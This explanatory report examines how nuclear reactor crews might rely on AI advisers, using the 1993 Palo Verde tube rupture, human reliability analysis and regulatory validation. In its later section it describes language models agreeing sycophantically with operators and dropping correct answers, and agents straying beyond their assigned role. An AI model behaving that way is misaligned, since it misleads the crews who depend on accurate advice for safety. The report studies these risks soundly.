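# Human-AI Interaction in Nuclear Control Rooms: What the Data Show and What Is Missing

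## Operators, AI advisers and the estimation of human error

Human-AI interaction in nuclear control rooms concerns reactor operators and the software that advises them. "Control" here means control of the reactor process, not of an AI system. An AI adviser uses machine learning or a language model to offer operators a diagnosis, a prediction or a recommended action, but does not act on the plant itself. Plants are adopting AI quickly, mostly for work outside the control room. Researchers have measured very little about how operators respond to AI advice, especially when it is wrong.

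Weighing advice in a control room was difficult before there were AI advisers. At about 4:34 on the morning of 14 March 1993, a tube ruptured inside a steam generator at Palo Verde Unit 2 in Arizona. In this type of reactor, radioactive water from the core flows through thin tubes and heats the clean water around them, which boils and drives the turbine. About 240 gallons of radioactive water a minute leaked through the broken tube into the clean water. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in *Information Notice No. 93-56* (1993), a radiation monitor on the steam line alarmed near the beginning of the event, and the operators correctly suspected a tube rupture. About ten minutes in, with coolant level and pressure falling, they shut the reactor down and turned to a diagnostic logic tree, a written chain of checks that leads to the procedure for a particular fault.

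The tree twice led the crew away from the correct diagnosis. It indicated a rupture only if a radiation monitor was in alarm when the crew read the step, and none was. The steam-line alarm had cleared after the shutdown because the nitrogen-16 that triggered it decays within seconds and the core was now making little more of it. An automatic isolation signal had cut off the monitors on the blowdown lines. The condenser exhaust monitor's alarm point was chosen for doses at the site boundary, and the monitor was out of calibration, reading a quarter to a sixth of the true activity. About five minutes after the crew passed a later check of the same monitors, two of them went into alarm, but the procedures did not let operators repeat a completed step. The crew isolated the steam generator 2 hours and 53 minutes after the rupture.

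Suppose an AI adviser had been running in that room. As the alarms come in, a panel shows the cause as an uncomplicated reactor trip (93 per cent), or as a rupture in steam generator 2, which contradicts the logic tree. The operators have their own suspicion, a procedure that indicates a different cause, and little time. Would they believe the panel? How often would they follow it when it was wrong, and can anyone estimate that before such a panel goes into service?

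### The crew and its procedures

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines an operator as an individual licensed to manipulate a facility's controls. An NRC draft rule defines a senior operator as one who may also direct the licensed work of other operators. Since 1983, US plants have had to keep a minimum number of both on shift at all times, a requirement that NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* traces to the accident at Three Mile Island. Many shifts also include a shift technical advisor, who brings engineering expertise, so the role of adviser predates AI. For plants licensed under the newer Part 53, the rules in the eCFR still bar people outside the licensed categories from manipulating the controls, with listed exceptions. An AI adviser that only recommends therefore leaves the decision,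 and the responsibility for it, with the licensed crew.

Candidates for a licence must score at least 80 per cent on a written examination, with no rounding up, as Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) explain in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*. They must also pass a written examination specific to their plant and an operating test, which under 10 CFR 55.45 covers the ability to work within the control-room team. Much of the training and testing takes place on simulators that model the plant's systems and consoles and let operators use its real procedures. A full-scope simulator reproduces the behaviour of the whole plant and its control room in real time.

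A simulator examination script, *Scenario 4*, illustrates how a crew divides the work during a tube rupture. The reactor operator reports falling coolant pressure and a radiation alarm on the condenser off-gas. The control room supervisor opens the relevant procedure for abnormal conditions. The reactor operator then starts safety injection, which pumps water into the cooling system, and the supervisor moves to the emergency procedure. Earlier in the script, a third operator notices that some feedwater pumps have failed to start and starts them by hand. Any advice therefore has to reach people who are busy with different parts of the job.

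*Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) divides the operators' response into four stages, taken from an NRC method for studying human error. Operators first detect that something is abnormal, usually through an alarm, and can miss the critical alarm among many. They then assess the situation by comparing alarms with displayed pressures, levels and trends, and may mistake one fault for another or believe a broken sensor. Next they plan a response, which includes judging how long they have, and finally they carry it out. Diagnosis belongs to the first two stages. Operators use it to choose an abnormal operating procedure if the plant is still running, or an emergency operating procedure after a shutdown. Large plants have so many abnormal procedures that choosing among them under time pressure is itself hard.

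Written procedures leave less room for error, but operators still have to interpret them. Liao, Forester, Dang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, reported on licensed crews at the Halden research simulator in Norway. In one scenario the crews lost all normal feedwater and had to start emergency cooling once the level in two of three steam generators fell below 12 per cent. The experimenters had made two of the level gauges stick just above that mark while the true level fell to zero. Seven of ten crews started the cooling only after the steam generators had run dry, all within 25 minutes of that point. Some operators in these studies followed the procedures literally while conditions grew worse, apparently to avoid further thinking under stress. Others relied on their own knowledge because the procedures did not fit the situation.

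### Kinds of AI adviser

AI can be used at any of the four stages, and *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes the main possibilities. An alarm filter sorts or suppresses alarms when a disturbance sets off more of them than anyone can read. Operators often recognise a fault from the pattern of its alarms, so a filter also changes the evidence they reason from. A fault-diagnosis system uses plant data to identify a probable cause. Procedure support finds the applicable procedure, tracks the crew's place in it or checks whether its conditions hold; *NuHF Claw* (2026) proposes an AI agent for this role. A language model can answer questions in ordinary sentences, drawing on manuals and records of past events. A single product may combine several of these functions.

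Most machine-learned diagnosis comes from a classifier, a model that assigns the current plant data to one of a fixed list of faults, often with a score for each. Cho and Lee list the conditions that make a wrong label likely: an event unlike anything in the training data, a faulty instrument, or a real plant that behaves differently from the simulator that produced the training runs. The operators at Palo Verde had a problem like the first of these. Their simulator exercises for a tube rupture always had at least one radiation monitor in alarm, and the NRC inspectors thought the operators had learned to expect one. A classifier trained on runs from those exercises could easily have learned the same pattern, and would then have given the same wrong result as the faulty logic tree during the actual rupture.

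A classifier's mistakes are at least repeatable. Bye notes that engineers can, to a certain extent, validate that such a model gives the same output for the same input, much as they would for conventional software. They can run it on a large set of simulated faults and record which ones it confuses.

A language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Asked about the Palo Verde alarms, for example, a model might have said that the steam-line alarm was probably spurious because it cleared after the shutdown. An operator who knew about nitrogen-16 would reject this false explanation, but a tired operator might not think of nitrogen-16. Hwang and colleagues identify the tendency to produce fluent but incorrect output as the obstacle common to every use of language models in nuclear operations.

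Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B, an open model, on past NRC exams in engineering fundamentals. The model is small enough to run on one workstation with no network connection, as a utility might require. Unmodified, it answered 51.94 per cent of the questions correctly and passed none of the 14 exams. After further training, and with reference handbooks to search, it passed 8. Larger models may well do better, but the exams leave out plant-specific rules and emergency procedures, and no written exam tests how a crew would act on the model's answers.

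Adding a language model to a good diagnostic tool can also make the tool's advice worse. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) had seven language models diagnose faults in a simulated chemical plant. The models were right 64.67 per cent of the time alone and 77.43 per cent of the time when the prompt included a classifier's diagnosis, but the classifier alone was right 83.33 per cent of the time. In 295 cases the classifier was right and the language model was initially wrong, and in 140 of these the model's final answer was still wrong. The models made the opposite error, dropping a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one, in 15 of 99 cases. Kim chose a classifier that made enough errors to study, so these percentages don't indicate what would happen with the best diagnostic tools. The experiment also had to allow for answers that changed between two identical requests,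 which makes it harder to vouch for an adviser after testing it once.

Bye contrasts systems that are correct 94 per cent of the time with nuclear process control, where the required failure rates are several orders of magnitude lower. None of the kinds of adviser described above comes near that standard on its own. An adviser doesn't strictly have to, because a crew decides whether to act on its advice, but safety then depends on how well the crew catches its errors.

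### From a human error to an accident frequency

A quantity of that sort would fit into probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which nuclear regulators already use. PRA calculates how likely accidents are from the probabilities of equipment failures and human errors. It addresses what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be, according to the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013). The calculation begins with an initiating event that disturbs normal operation, such as a tube rupture, then follows the sequences of successes and failures that could end in core damage.

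Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies possible human errors and estimates their probabilities using data, models or expert judgment. The PRA includes each error as a human failure event. The error may be one of omission, where someone fails to do what the situation requires, or one of commission, where someone does the wrong thing. The human error probability (HEP) is the estimated chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task in a defined situation.

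Take some invented but convenient numbers. A steam generator tube ruptures at a given plant with a frequency of 0.002 per year, or once in 500 years. The crew fails to identify and isolate the damaged steam generator in time with a probability of 0.01. Given that failure, the remaining safeguards fail to protect the core with a probability of 0.05. The frequency of the whole sequence is the product:

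0.002 per year × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000001 per year

That is once in a million years of operation. If the HEP is really 0.05, the result becomes 0.000005, or once in 200,000 years. The estimated frequency of this accident is then five times as high, with no change to the plant's hardware. A full PRA adds up many such sequences, so the effect on total risk depends on how much the others contribute.

Analysts adjust an HEP through performance shaping factors, the conditions that raise or lower the chance of error. *Performance Shaping Factors as Operator Performance Measures for Validation* (Mortenson and Boring, 2018) describes them as aspects of the task, the environment or the individual that many HRA methods use as multipliers on a nominal probability. In the example, an analyst who judged that misleading instruments make a diagnosis error five times as likely would multiply 0.01 by 5.

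The Halden experiments suggest how strong the effect of such conditions can be. Fourteen crews faced a plain tube rupture, and one failed to identify and isolate the steam generator within the study's criterion. When a steam-line break accompanied the rupture and the radiation indications failed, seven of the fourteen did not meet the criterion. Liao and colleagues warn against entering 1/14 and 7/14 in the formula. The study's criteria were in several cases stricter than those of an ordinary PRA, and a number of the crews that missed a criterion later completed the task and managed the event. Fourteen trials are also too few to estimate rare errors precisely; where no crew failed, the plausible range for the HEP still spanned about three orders of magnitude. Because the harder scenario added both a steam-line break and failed indications, the additional failures can't be attributed to the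 lost indications alone.

An AI adviser would affect the calculation by changing the human error probability (HEP). The HEP could fall if the crew accepts a correct diagnosis early and rise if the crew follows a wrong one. An analyst needs to know how crews respond to both correct and incorrect advice to estimate the size of these changes.

### Trust, reliance, automation bias and transparency

Trust is an operator's attitude towards the adviser. An operator who expects the diagnosis panel to be right about a leak trusts it, whether or not that expectation is sound. Bye notes that engineers often use "trust" to mean a property of the system, its record of correct answers, and proposes calling that trustworthiness instead. People sometimes trust a system that gives wrong answers or distrust one that is always right. Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is in the current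 situation. A crew with calibrated trust might accept the panel's diagnosis of a tripped pump but check its diagnoses carefully once a sensor has failed.

Reliance is what the operator does with the advice, and it can differ from trust. A supervisor who doubts the AI adviser may still open the procedure it recommends because time is short and nobody has a better idea. Another who trusts it may check every diagnosis against the gauges out of habit. A questionnaire would measure the difference in their trust, but only a record of their actions shows their reliance, and it is the actions that change a human error probability (HEP).

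Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to take the absence of a warning as reassurance, without enough independent checking. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) divides the resulting errors into omission and commission, terms also used in HRA, but defines them in relation to the aid's behaviour. An error of omission occurs if the panel shows no sign of a tube rupture and the crew therefore never looks at the trend in steam-side radiation. An error of commission occurs if the panel reports a steam-line break and the crew acts on it although the level in one steam generator keeps rising. The paper draws mainly on evidence from medicine and aviation, where experts were less prone to the bias than novices but not immune. It concerns engineers who review safety documents over months, and its evidence does not establish how strong the bias would be in a control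 room crew trained to check.

Transparency is how far an interface shows what an automated system is doing and why. Bye uses Skraaning and Jamieson's distinction between seeing into a system, meaning its inner workings, and seeing through it to its function and the grounds for its conclusions. Bye considers the first out of reach for AI but the second worth attempting. Cho and Lee's display attempts the second. It offers several candidate causes with confidence levels, marks the plant systems that contributed to the diagnosis, and shows which entry conditions for the matching procedure are met. It also flags suspect sensors and gives the time left before an automatic shutdown. At Palo Verde, a display like this might have shown the crew that the blowdown monitors were isolated and that the lack of alarms from them was therefore uninformative. Cho and Lee have not yet tested their display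 with operators.

Specialists disagree about how much new data is needed to estimate operator error when AI gives advice. Bye and others expect existing methods of human reliability analysis to carry over, because those methods start from the operator's role rather than the software. Others think AI advice can mislead operators in new ways, and that only experiments with licensed crews, some of them given deliberately wrong advice, can provide the data. A third group would fill the gap with simulation and experience from systems in use.

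## The view that established methods carry over to AI

At a conference of risk analysts in July 2026, Andreas Bye of the Halden Human-Technology-Organization Project, a research programme in Norway, made the main case for keeping existing methods. Bye accepts that digital controls and automation can produce failure modes that analysts of human error have to add to their work. But he suggests that an automated aid built with AI may not add more failure modes than one built without it, because the analysis depends on the human's role towards the technology, however engineers have implemented it. Most modern human reliability analysis (HRA) methods start from the human, so in his view analysts can keep using them.

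The Palo Verde rupture fits this argument well, although Bye does not use it. An analyst of the crew's error would list the indications the operators could see, the time they had, what their training had led them to expect and the rule against repeating a step. Nearly everything on that list would stay the same if the written logic tree were replaced with a classifier that read the same monitors and gave the same wrong answer.

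### Where the software sits

Bye starts with the control loop, meaning the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. Its innermost part is ordinary process automation, such as a controller that keeps the water in a tank at a set level. A safety loop around this shuts the plant down in an emergency. The full loop also includes the operators, who work from the control room and from local controls elsewhere in the plant.

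At an NRC conference in 2024, a speaker described a machine-learning agent that controlled the level of a tank in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller would not work. After training, it controlled the level perfectly. Bye thinks a nuclear plant might rely on such an agent if engineers can restrict its inputs and what it can change. They can then test it over the whole range of its intended use. These restrictions and tests address what can go wrong and how likely it is, while separate safety systems limit the consequences if the controller fails.

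Bye is more cautious about the safety loop. Engineers protect it by building the same function in different ways, so that one defect cannot disable every version, and by keeping analogue backups. They also use formal methods, which prove mathematically what software will do. The industry has hesitated to put even conventional digital equipment in the safety loop. Bye sees a possible role for AI if it runs alongside conventional equipment and the claim that the plant is safe rests on that equipment alone.

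An AI adviser is part of the full loop, where confinement works differently. Engineers can restrict the adviser to a screen, but its advice reaches people who can operate much of the plant. The crew's judgment is the first safeguard against a wrong recommendation. Bye asks whether an adviser would always have to be right and whether operators would trust it to the right degree. Researchers have studied such questions about automation for years, which is part of Bye's point. But testing the software alone can't answer them, so the tank example supports Bye's framing of the problem more than it supports any particular adviser.

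System engineers, who work outside the loop, already use machine learning to track the condition of equipment for maintenance, and Halden researchers began working on such tools in the 1990s. The engineers do not have to watch the plant minute by minute, so they have time to check a result before anyone acts on it. But if a model wrongly rates a worn pump as healthy and they miss the error, the pump may fail months later when the operators need it. HRA already has a category, type A, for failures that people introduce during maintenance and that stay hidden until something else goes wrong.

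The same software can be used offline or in the control room. An engineer who uses a language model to search old event reports for ways to improve the plant is working offline. If the plant connects that model to a system that advises operators during a disturbance, Bye would treat it like any other adviser in the control room. The model is the same in both cases, but its user and the time available to check its output are different.

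### Fixed requirements, different technology

Bye concludes from this that engineers should first establish who will use a system and for what, and then derive the requirements for testing it. The requirements on the development process and the finished product should be the same whatever technology the system uses, because using a neural network doesn't justify a higher risk of an accident.

Bye distinguishes between kinds of AI, however. Classifiers are easier to validate than language models, so regulators will have to constrain the two differently. The safety target stays the same, but showing that a system meets it can take much more work. For some systems this may be impossible, and the established method then works as intended by excluding them.

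The size of the worst possible accident also matters. Bye can imagine a fully autonomous reactor on the moon or deep underground in a remote place, where a failure would harm few people, but expects some human oversight to remain a requirement for ordinary power plants.

Bye wrote partly in response to a slogan from a March 2026 NRC conference, that AI and autonomous technologies "redefine operational boundaries". Bye thinks people should first set the boundaries according to risk, then decide what technology may operate within them. While preparing the paper, Bye gave its abstract to the AI assistant Copilot and asked for a full draft. Bye discarded the draft, which mainly concluded that AI redefines the boundaries.

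### Designing the work before testing it

The argument relies on human factors engineering, the practice of designing equipment and jobs around what people can do. Bye wants designers to write a concept of operations at the start of a project, setting out what each person and system will do. Designers have often defined the operator's role late in the project. For an AI adviser, the concept of operations would specify who in the crew sees the advice, which independent indications they check before acting on it, and what they do when the advice conflicts with the procedure. Designers can then test, revise and retest these arrangements on a simulator.

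Halden researchers have used established methods to study an earlier change of technology. In *Digital I&C Safety Assurance and Human Performance*, Bye, Gran and colleagues report an experiment in which operators had to move from digital screens to conventional panels in the middle of a scenario, as they might if the digital system failed. The switch did not make performance worse, and workload fell. Two crews found the change fairly unproblematic, given enough training, while a third remained sceptical. With so few crews the result is only suggestive, but the experiment required no new theory of human error. The researchers also warn that people may find failures of automation hard to handle, and recommend evaluating a new digital system together with the performance of its users.

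In the United States, regulators review this work with the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). Its third revision, from 2012, has twelve elements. An applicant studies operating experience, divides functions between people and machines, breaks the human functions into tasks, and derives the displays, procedures and training from those tasks. Designers test parts of the interface along the way. Near the end, crews operate the complete system on a simulator, with its real procedures, in a step called integrated system validation. After the plant adopts the design, the licensee keeps monitoring how people perform with it.

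An AI adviser added to an existing plant would probably need such a validation. The NRC expects to review one for any modification that may change operators' tasks, make them more demanding, or affect displays and procedures in ways that could degrade performance. An adviser that suggests diagnoses, for example, changes how operators diagnose problems.

Nobody who helped design the system may belong to the validation team. The participants should be licensed operators, not trainers or engineers, and the applicant should not pick crews known for good performance. Participants practise until their performance levels off, but never on the scenarios chosen for the test. During each run, the testers record the state of the plant, the tasks the crew completes or omits, and any actions it should not have taken. They also measure the crew's workload and how accurately it understands the plant's condition.

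The NRC wants the test scenarios to include failed sensors and automation, sudden jumps in workload, situations set up to provoke human error, and tasks that the written procedures do not fully cover. It does not want applicants to fill the test with textbook accidents or scenarios that everyone expects to end well. Its example is a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors have failed. A crew trying out a new AI adviser could therefore face something very close to the Palo Verde event.

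### What a validation can show

If ten crews went through that scenario and three accepted a wrong diagnosis from the adviser, the recordings would help the designers find out where each of those three stopped checking. If those runs failed a pass/fail measure, the applicant would have to resolve the problem before the design could go ahead. A validation can also expose a bad assumption in the risk assessment. The NRC asks applicants to check the HRA's assumptions about important human actions in the accident sequences that contribute most to risk, including how operators reach a diagnosis.

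A clean result is harder to interpret. Suppose all ten crews succeed. If the true HEP were 0.25, ten independent crews would still all succeed about 6 per cent of the time:

0.75^10 ≈ 0.06

By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test therefore cannot rule out an HEP of 0.25. To rule out anything above 0.01, the value in the earlier tube-rupture example, the applicant would need about 300 independent runs without a failure. No plant has that many crews, and repeated runs by the same crew are not independent. The NRC asks applicants to combine measurements with qualitative analysis, allow a margin of error, and document the test's limitations.

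The crews may also never see the adviser make a mistake during the test. If it is wrong in 5 per cent of situations, the chance of this in a test of 20 runs is 36 per cent. Testers can avoid this by making it give wrong advice. The sampling list in NUREG-0711 covers lost displays and failed sensors but does not mention an adviser that is working normally and is wrong. An applicant could add this case under the heading of situations that provoke human error, but an applicant who followed the list item by item might not think of it.

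Validation also cannot test habits that take years to form. A crew in a validation has trained recently and knows that people are watching. The same crew may check the adviser less carefully after two years of consistently correct advice. The NRC notes a related limitation, that tests usually lack the conflicts between production and safety that arise in a real plant. Monitoring after installation could detect some of the decline in checking if someone records what the adviser recommended and what the operators did about it.

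### Regulators on AI and human oversight

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the UK (ONR) and the United States (NRC), discusses an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions. The regulators write that no standard deals specifically with such a system, but many existing ones cover control rooms, software and the classification of safety functions. A plant owner would apply those standards, identify the gaps that AI creates, and find ways to manage the remaining risk. This approach is close to Bye's position. The paper sets no requirements and is not official guidance.

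CNSC, ONR and NRC sort AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how much autonomy the system has. When a failure could seriously affect safety, much depends on whether a person can verify the output before anyone acts on it. The same AI adviser, which only recommends, may allow this check in one situation but not in another, depending on the time available. An engineer may have a week to check a suggested cause of slow pump wear, whereas a crew responding to a tube rupture has only minutes and needs them for other work.

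The three regulators also explain why checking an AI system differs from checking ordinary instruments. Operators can memorise the logic of a conventional circuit and usually notice when it malfunctions. They trust their gauges because they are reliable and predictable. An AI system gives little information about how it reached its output, so operators may second-guess all of its output, or may come to assume that it is always right and stop being an effective backup. Bye would point out that both reactions are familiar from automation.

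A harder problem for Bye's argument is that, according to CNSC, ONR and NRC, nobody yet has a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. Likelihood is one of the three questions on which risk assessment rests. The regulators suggest relying on the surrounding system instead, for example by using conventional software to keep the AI's outputs within a safe range. That works for a controller that must never open a valve too far, and it would stop an AI adviser from recommending an action that is always forbidden. But if the adviser picked the wrong fault from a list of ordinary ones, the software would not block it and the crew would have to catch the error.

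The NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and concluded in October 2024 that the framework is generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) likewise found that established safety and risk assessment methods can still be used for systems that include AI. It added that AI can fail less predictably than traditional software and that there is often little real-world data for comparing it with the alternatives.

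ONR reached this view by working through two proposed uses of AI with industry, one in weld inspection and one in nuclear waste. In the first, AI would sort X-ray images of welds, and a radiographer would review every image with an actionable defect and a sample of the rest. People in both jobs can usually stop and look again, so the exercise provides little evidence about a crew during an accident. ONR does list oversight difficulties that a control room would share, such as staying attentive, avoiding fatigue and handing over tasks in an emergency.

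In an international exercise under the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), regulators, plant operators and developers examined AI that looks for anomalies in live plant data and drew up a mock safety case, as Nuclear News reported in *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They concluded that explainability alone does not make an AI system safe enough where the safety implications are high, according to the NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. Plants would still need defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The participants also recommended new work on standards for validating AI and on the practical limits of its use.

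These regulators agree with Bye that the existing framework applies. They reached that view through workshops and document reviews, without measuring how operators respond to an adviser. There is also little experience to draw on. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) describes the industry's adoption of AI as nascent, with pilot projects and limited deployment.

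### Operators who mostly watch

Bye concedes that many research questions remain open, and the most worrying ones concern the operators. As automation takes over manual work, their job shifts towards monitoring and review. It is unclear whether they can still intervene after a long period of only watching, or whether their skills will decline. Bye also asks whether a future generation that has never operated a plant by hand could competently review a machine's work. Yet Bye is sure that plants will continue to need people, because designers always make some assumptions that turn out to be false.

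Research from other industries gives some reason for concern. *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight* (Johnsen and Park, 2025) draws on accidents and expert interviews from fields such as aviation, shipping and oil and gas. Johnsen and Park point out that supervising an automated system is monotonous and dulls attention, but a crisis demands a quick and skilled response. They observe that people can need 10 minutes to notice a critical situation, understand it and act correctly. The figure was not measured on reactor crews, who train heavily for emergencies and work with procedures, but it suggests that requiring a human overseer achieves little if that person has only two minutes to respond. Johnsen and Park therefore want designers to show that a person can stay in control, given the workload, alarms and training.

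In HRA, an analyst can treat faded skill or low vigilance as a performance shaping factor and raise the HEP accordingly. ONR expects safety cases for AI to consider how growing reliance on it will affect staff skills, soon after its introduction and in the long term. But the analyst has to choose a multiplier, and a method developed for crews who diagnose faults themselves does not provide one for crews who have spent five years confirming an AI adviser's diagnoses.

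Bye suggests one remedy but admits that it may be too wild. A language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to keep thinking for themselves. Few regulators would allow deliberate errors in a working control room, but instructors could try the idea on a training simulator and learn how often their crews catch the bad advice.

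## The view that AI advisers need new experiments with operators

Bye's argument is most convincing for an adviser that behaves like older automation, as a classifier largely does because its mistakes are repeatable. The case for new experiments is mainly about language models. Operators can talk with one, so it resembles a colleague in some ways and an instrument in others. Data on how often crews catch a colleague's mistake or a faulty gauge may not show how often they would catch a language model's mistakes.

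Much of this case comes from Michael Hildebrandt, who works at the same Norwegian institute as Bye. *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes the weaknesses of language models and what they could mean for a reactor crew. This online knowledge base draws on six reports he wrote about AI in nuclear operations.

### Changing answers and convincing reasons

A language model chooses each successive piece of text partly at random from the likely continuations, so the same question can produce different answers. *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, from Idaho National Laboratory (INL), lists this variation among the deficiencies that limit the models' uses. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully prevent it, because tiny rounding differences between runs can still change the text.

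Nuclear AI Wiki's *Non-Determinism* illustrates the problem with a shift change. The outgoing crew asks the AI for an assessment of the plant, the incoming crew asks the same question moments later, and the answers differ although the plant has not changed. Suppose the model misdiagnoses a particular set of readings in one run out of ten (an invented figure). Two crews asking separately would then get conflicting answers 18 per cent of the time:

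2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

Each crew sees one answer, and nothing on the screen shows that another run might have given a different one. The operators would have to ask again to find out, and during an emergency they would need a reason to take the time. For some readings, the model may give the wrong diagnosis every time, and asking again would then only make the crew more confident in it.

Variation also affects testing, since a crew may do well in a validation scenario only because the model happened to give good output. After a real event, investigators may be unable to reproduce what the operators saw, so Hildebrandt recommends that plants record every output word for word.

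Wrong answers can also come with convincing reasons. The false explanation imagined earlier for the Palo Verde alarms started from the fact that the steam-line alarm had cleared, so an operator who compared it with the displays would find that they agreed. To catch the error, the operator would have to notice that the explanation gave the wrong cause for a true observation, which takes knowledge of the plant and a moment to think.

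UC Irvine's *People overestimate reliability of AI-assisted language tools* (2025) describes a study in which people generally overestimated how accurate language models were. Momoh's thesis on oil production, *A Systems Approach to Redesigning Human-AI Interactions in Gaslift Operations* (2025), examined a task closer to plant diagnosis. In it, 131 people rated their trust in a language model's answers about a fault in a well. Clear writing, cited sources and a confidence score were all associated with higher trust, and a wrong answer can have all three. But the participants did not act on the answers. The four versions of the model also differed in both accuracy and tone, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of wording.

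It is less clear that explanations make wrong advice more dangerous. Stein cites a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. An accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased model also explained its advice, accuracy fell by 9.1 points, which was not statistically different from 11.3. The study therefore did not show that explanations either protected clinicians from the biased advice or made it more harmful. A language model's explanations could be more helpful or more harmful to a reactor crew than these were to clinicians.

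### Conversation and agreement

Designers can list everything a conventional diagnostic display might show, but not everything that a system built to answer any question in any wording might say. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) examines a shared chat between operators and several AI agents, each a language model with its own role, such as tracking alarms or finding procedures. An agent works from a snapshot of the plant data taken when it receives a question. If an alarm arrives while the agent is composing its answer, the answer may be well reasoned but out of date.

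Operators would have to check the time of an AI agent's data as well as the time of its message, because the data may predate a new alarm that a colleague in the room would have heard. They would also need to notice when an agent exceeds its role, for example when it is asked for the right procedure but starts recommending a strategy. If an agent stalls or times out, operators may mistake its silence for a lack of objection.

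Open dialogue also makes experiments harder to design. Two crews facing the same fault will ask different questions and get different advice, so their results are hard to compare. An experimenter can script the answers, but this removes some of the conversation the experiment was supposed to study.

Language models also tend to agree with the person asking. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Sycophancy* traces this habit to training that rewards the answers human raters prefer, since raters tend to prefer agreement. When a user disputes a correct answer, the model often abandons it. Suppose the supervisor at Palo Verde had typed that no radiation monitor was in alarm, so this was probably an ordinary trip. A model with this habit would have been inclined to agree, just as it would if the supervisor had called the event a tube rupture. The crew would have to notice that the answer depended on how they had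 phrased the question.

Hildebrandt's recommendations conflict on how to prevent this. Nuclear AI Wiki's page on sycophancy recommends that operators consult the AI before they form a view, so that they cannot influence its answer. Its *Automation Bias* page recommends writing down their own assessment first, so that the AI cannot influence them. A crew could prevent both kinds of influence by recording its view and leaving it out of the question to the AI. But operators discuss their ideas aloud, and Hildebrandt's shared chat may include transcripts of what they say. An experiment could compare the two orders and test whether crews follow either one while alarms are sounding.

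### Updates and shared errors

A software update can leave a crew trusting its AI adviser too much or too little. If the crew has learned to double-check the adviser whenever a sensor fails, an update could correct that weakness and introduce another. The adviser's name and screen would look the same, so the crew would have to notice that its experience no longer applied. CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that some AI systems stay fixed while others keep changing as they take in new data. With a system that keeps changing, there may be no announced update to prompt the crew to reassess it.

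*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for checking language models at every stage, including after release. It includes checks on whether a system's performance has drifted and whether it still works for its users. The framework allows a lighter set of tests after a minor update, but developers would still have to judge which updates are minor for the crew. A small change in average accuracy could hide a large change for one type of fault.

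Frequent model updates also weaken the case for expensive experiments. A study of one model may be of little use for its successor two years later. The results would stay useful longer if researchers varied features that many advisers share, such as the stated confidence of a wrong diagnosis, and measured how crews responded.

The last reason concerns systems with several agents. Suppose each of three agents is wrong in 10 per cent of cases. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 0.1 per cent:

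0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If the agents share a language model and make the same errors, the figure could be as high as 10 per cent. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Monoculture Collapse* explains why common remedies do little to reduce these shared errors. Running the model again changes the wording or the random choices but doesn't fill the gaps in its knowledge, and giving the agents different documents gives them different facts but doesn't change how they reason. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns against treating agreement among such agents as independent evidence.

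Operators might see an alarm agent, a procedure agent and a safety reviewer all support the same diagnosis. If all three use the same model, operators would need to know this and give the agents' agreement little more weight than a single answer. That may be difficult for crews used to redundant instruments, which often provide separate evidence.

### What human advisers and older software already do

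Defenders of the established methods can reply that much of this is familiar. A shift technical advisor may give a different opinion on a different day, argue well for a wrong diagnosis or defer to the supervisor. The Palo Verde operators, who had trained on the same simulator exercises, were also prone to making the same error as each other. Expert systems, an older kind of AI that applies rules written by specialists, could explain their conclusions long before language models existed, but the explanations were only as good as the rules.

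Experts have also followed wrong advice from machines much simpler than language models. Stein describes cockpit simulations in which pilots followed incorrect automated recommendations that contradicted their earlier judgments. Some shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying beforehand that they would not.

The reply deals well with updates, because a plant can freeze the version it has tested and treat a replacement like any other modification, with new validation and training. It also partly answers the worry about shared errors, which nuclear engineers know as common cause failure. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Common Cause Failure* itself analyses them that way, although it considers using different models only a partial defence. Engineers can estimate how much the agents' errors overlap without putting a crew in a simulator, but they need to test crews to learn how much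 weight operators give to three agents that agree.

Variation between runs is mainly a problem for testers. Designers could reduce its effect on operators by running the model several times and displaying any disagreement. They could also address stale answers by showing the time of the data on the screen, though a busy crew may not read it.

Advice is harder to dismiss when it comes with a convincing explanation, and a language model's wrong answer may read as confidently as a right one. Operators get to know their colleagues, and can hear hesitation in their voices or ask what they saw. An expert system could also be confidently wrong, but specialists could inspect the rules behind its conclusion. Existing data on human advisers and older software do not show how much these differences matter to a trained crew.

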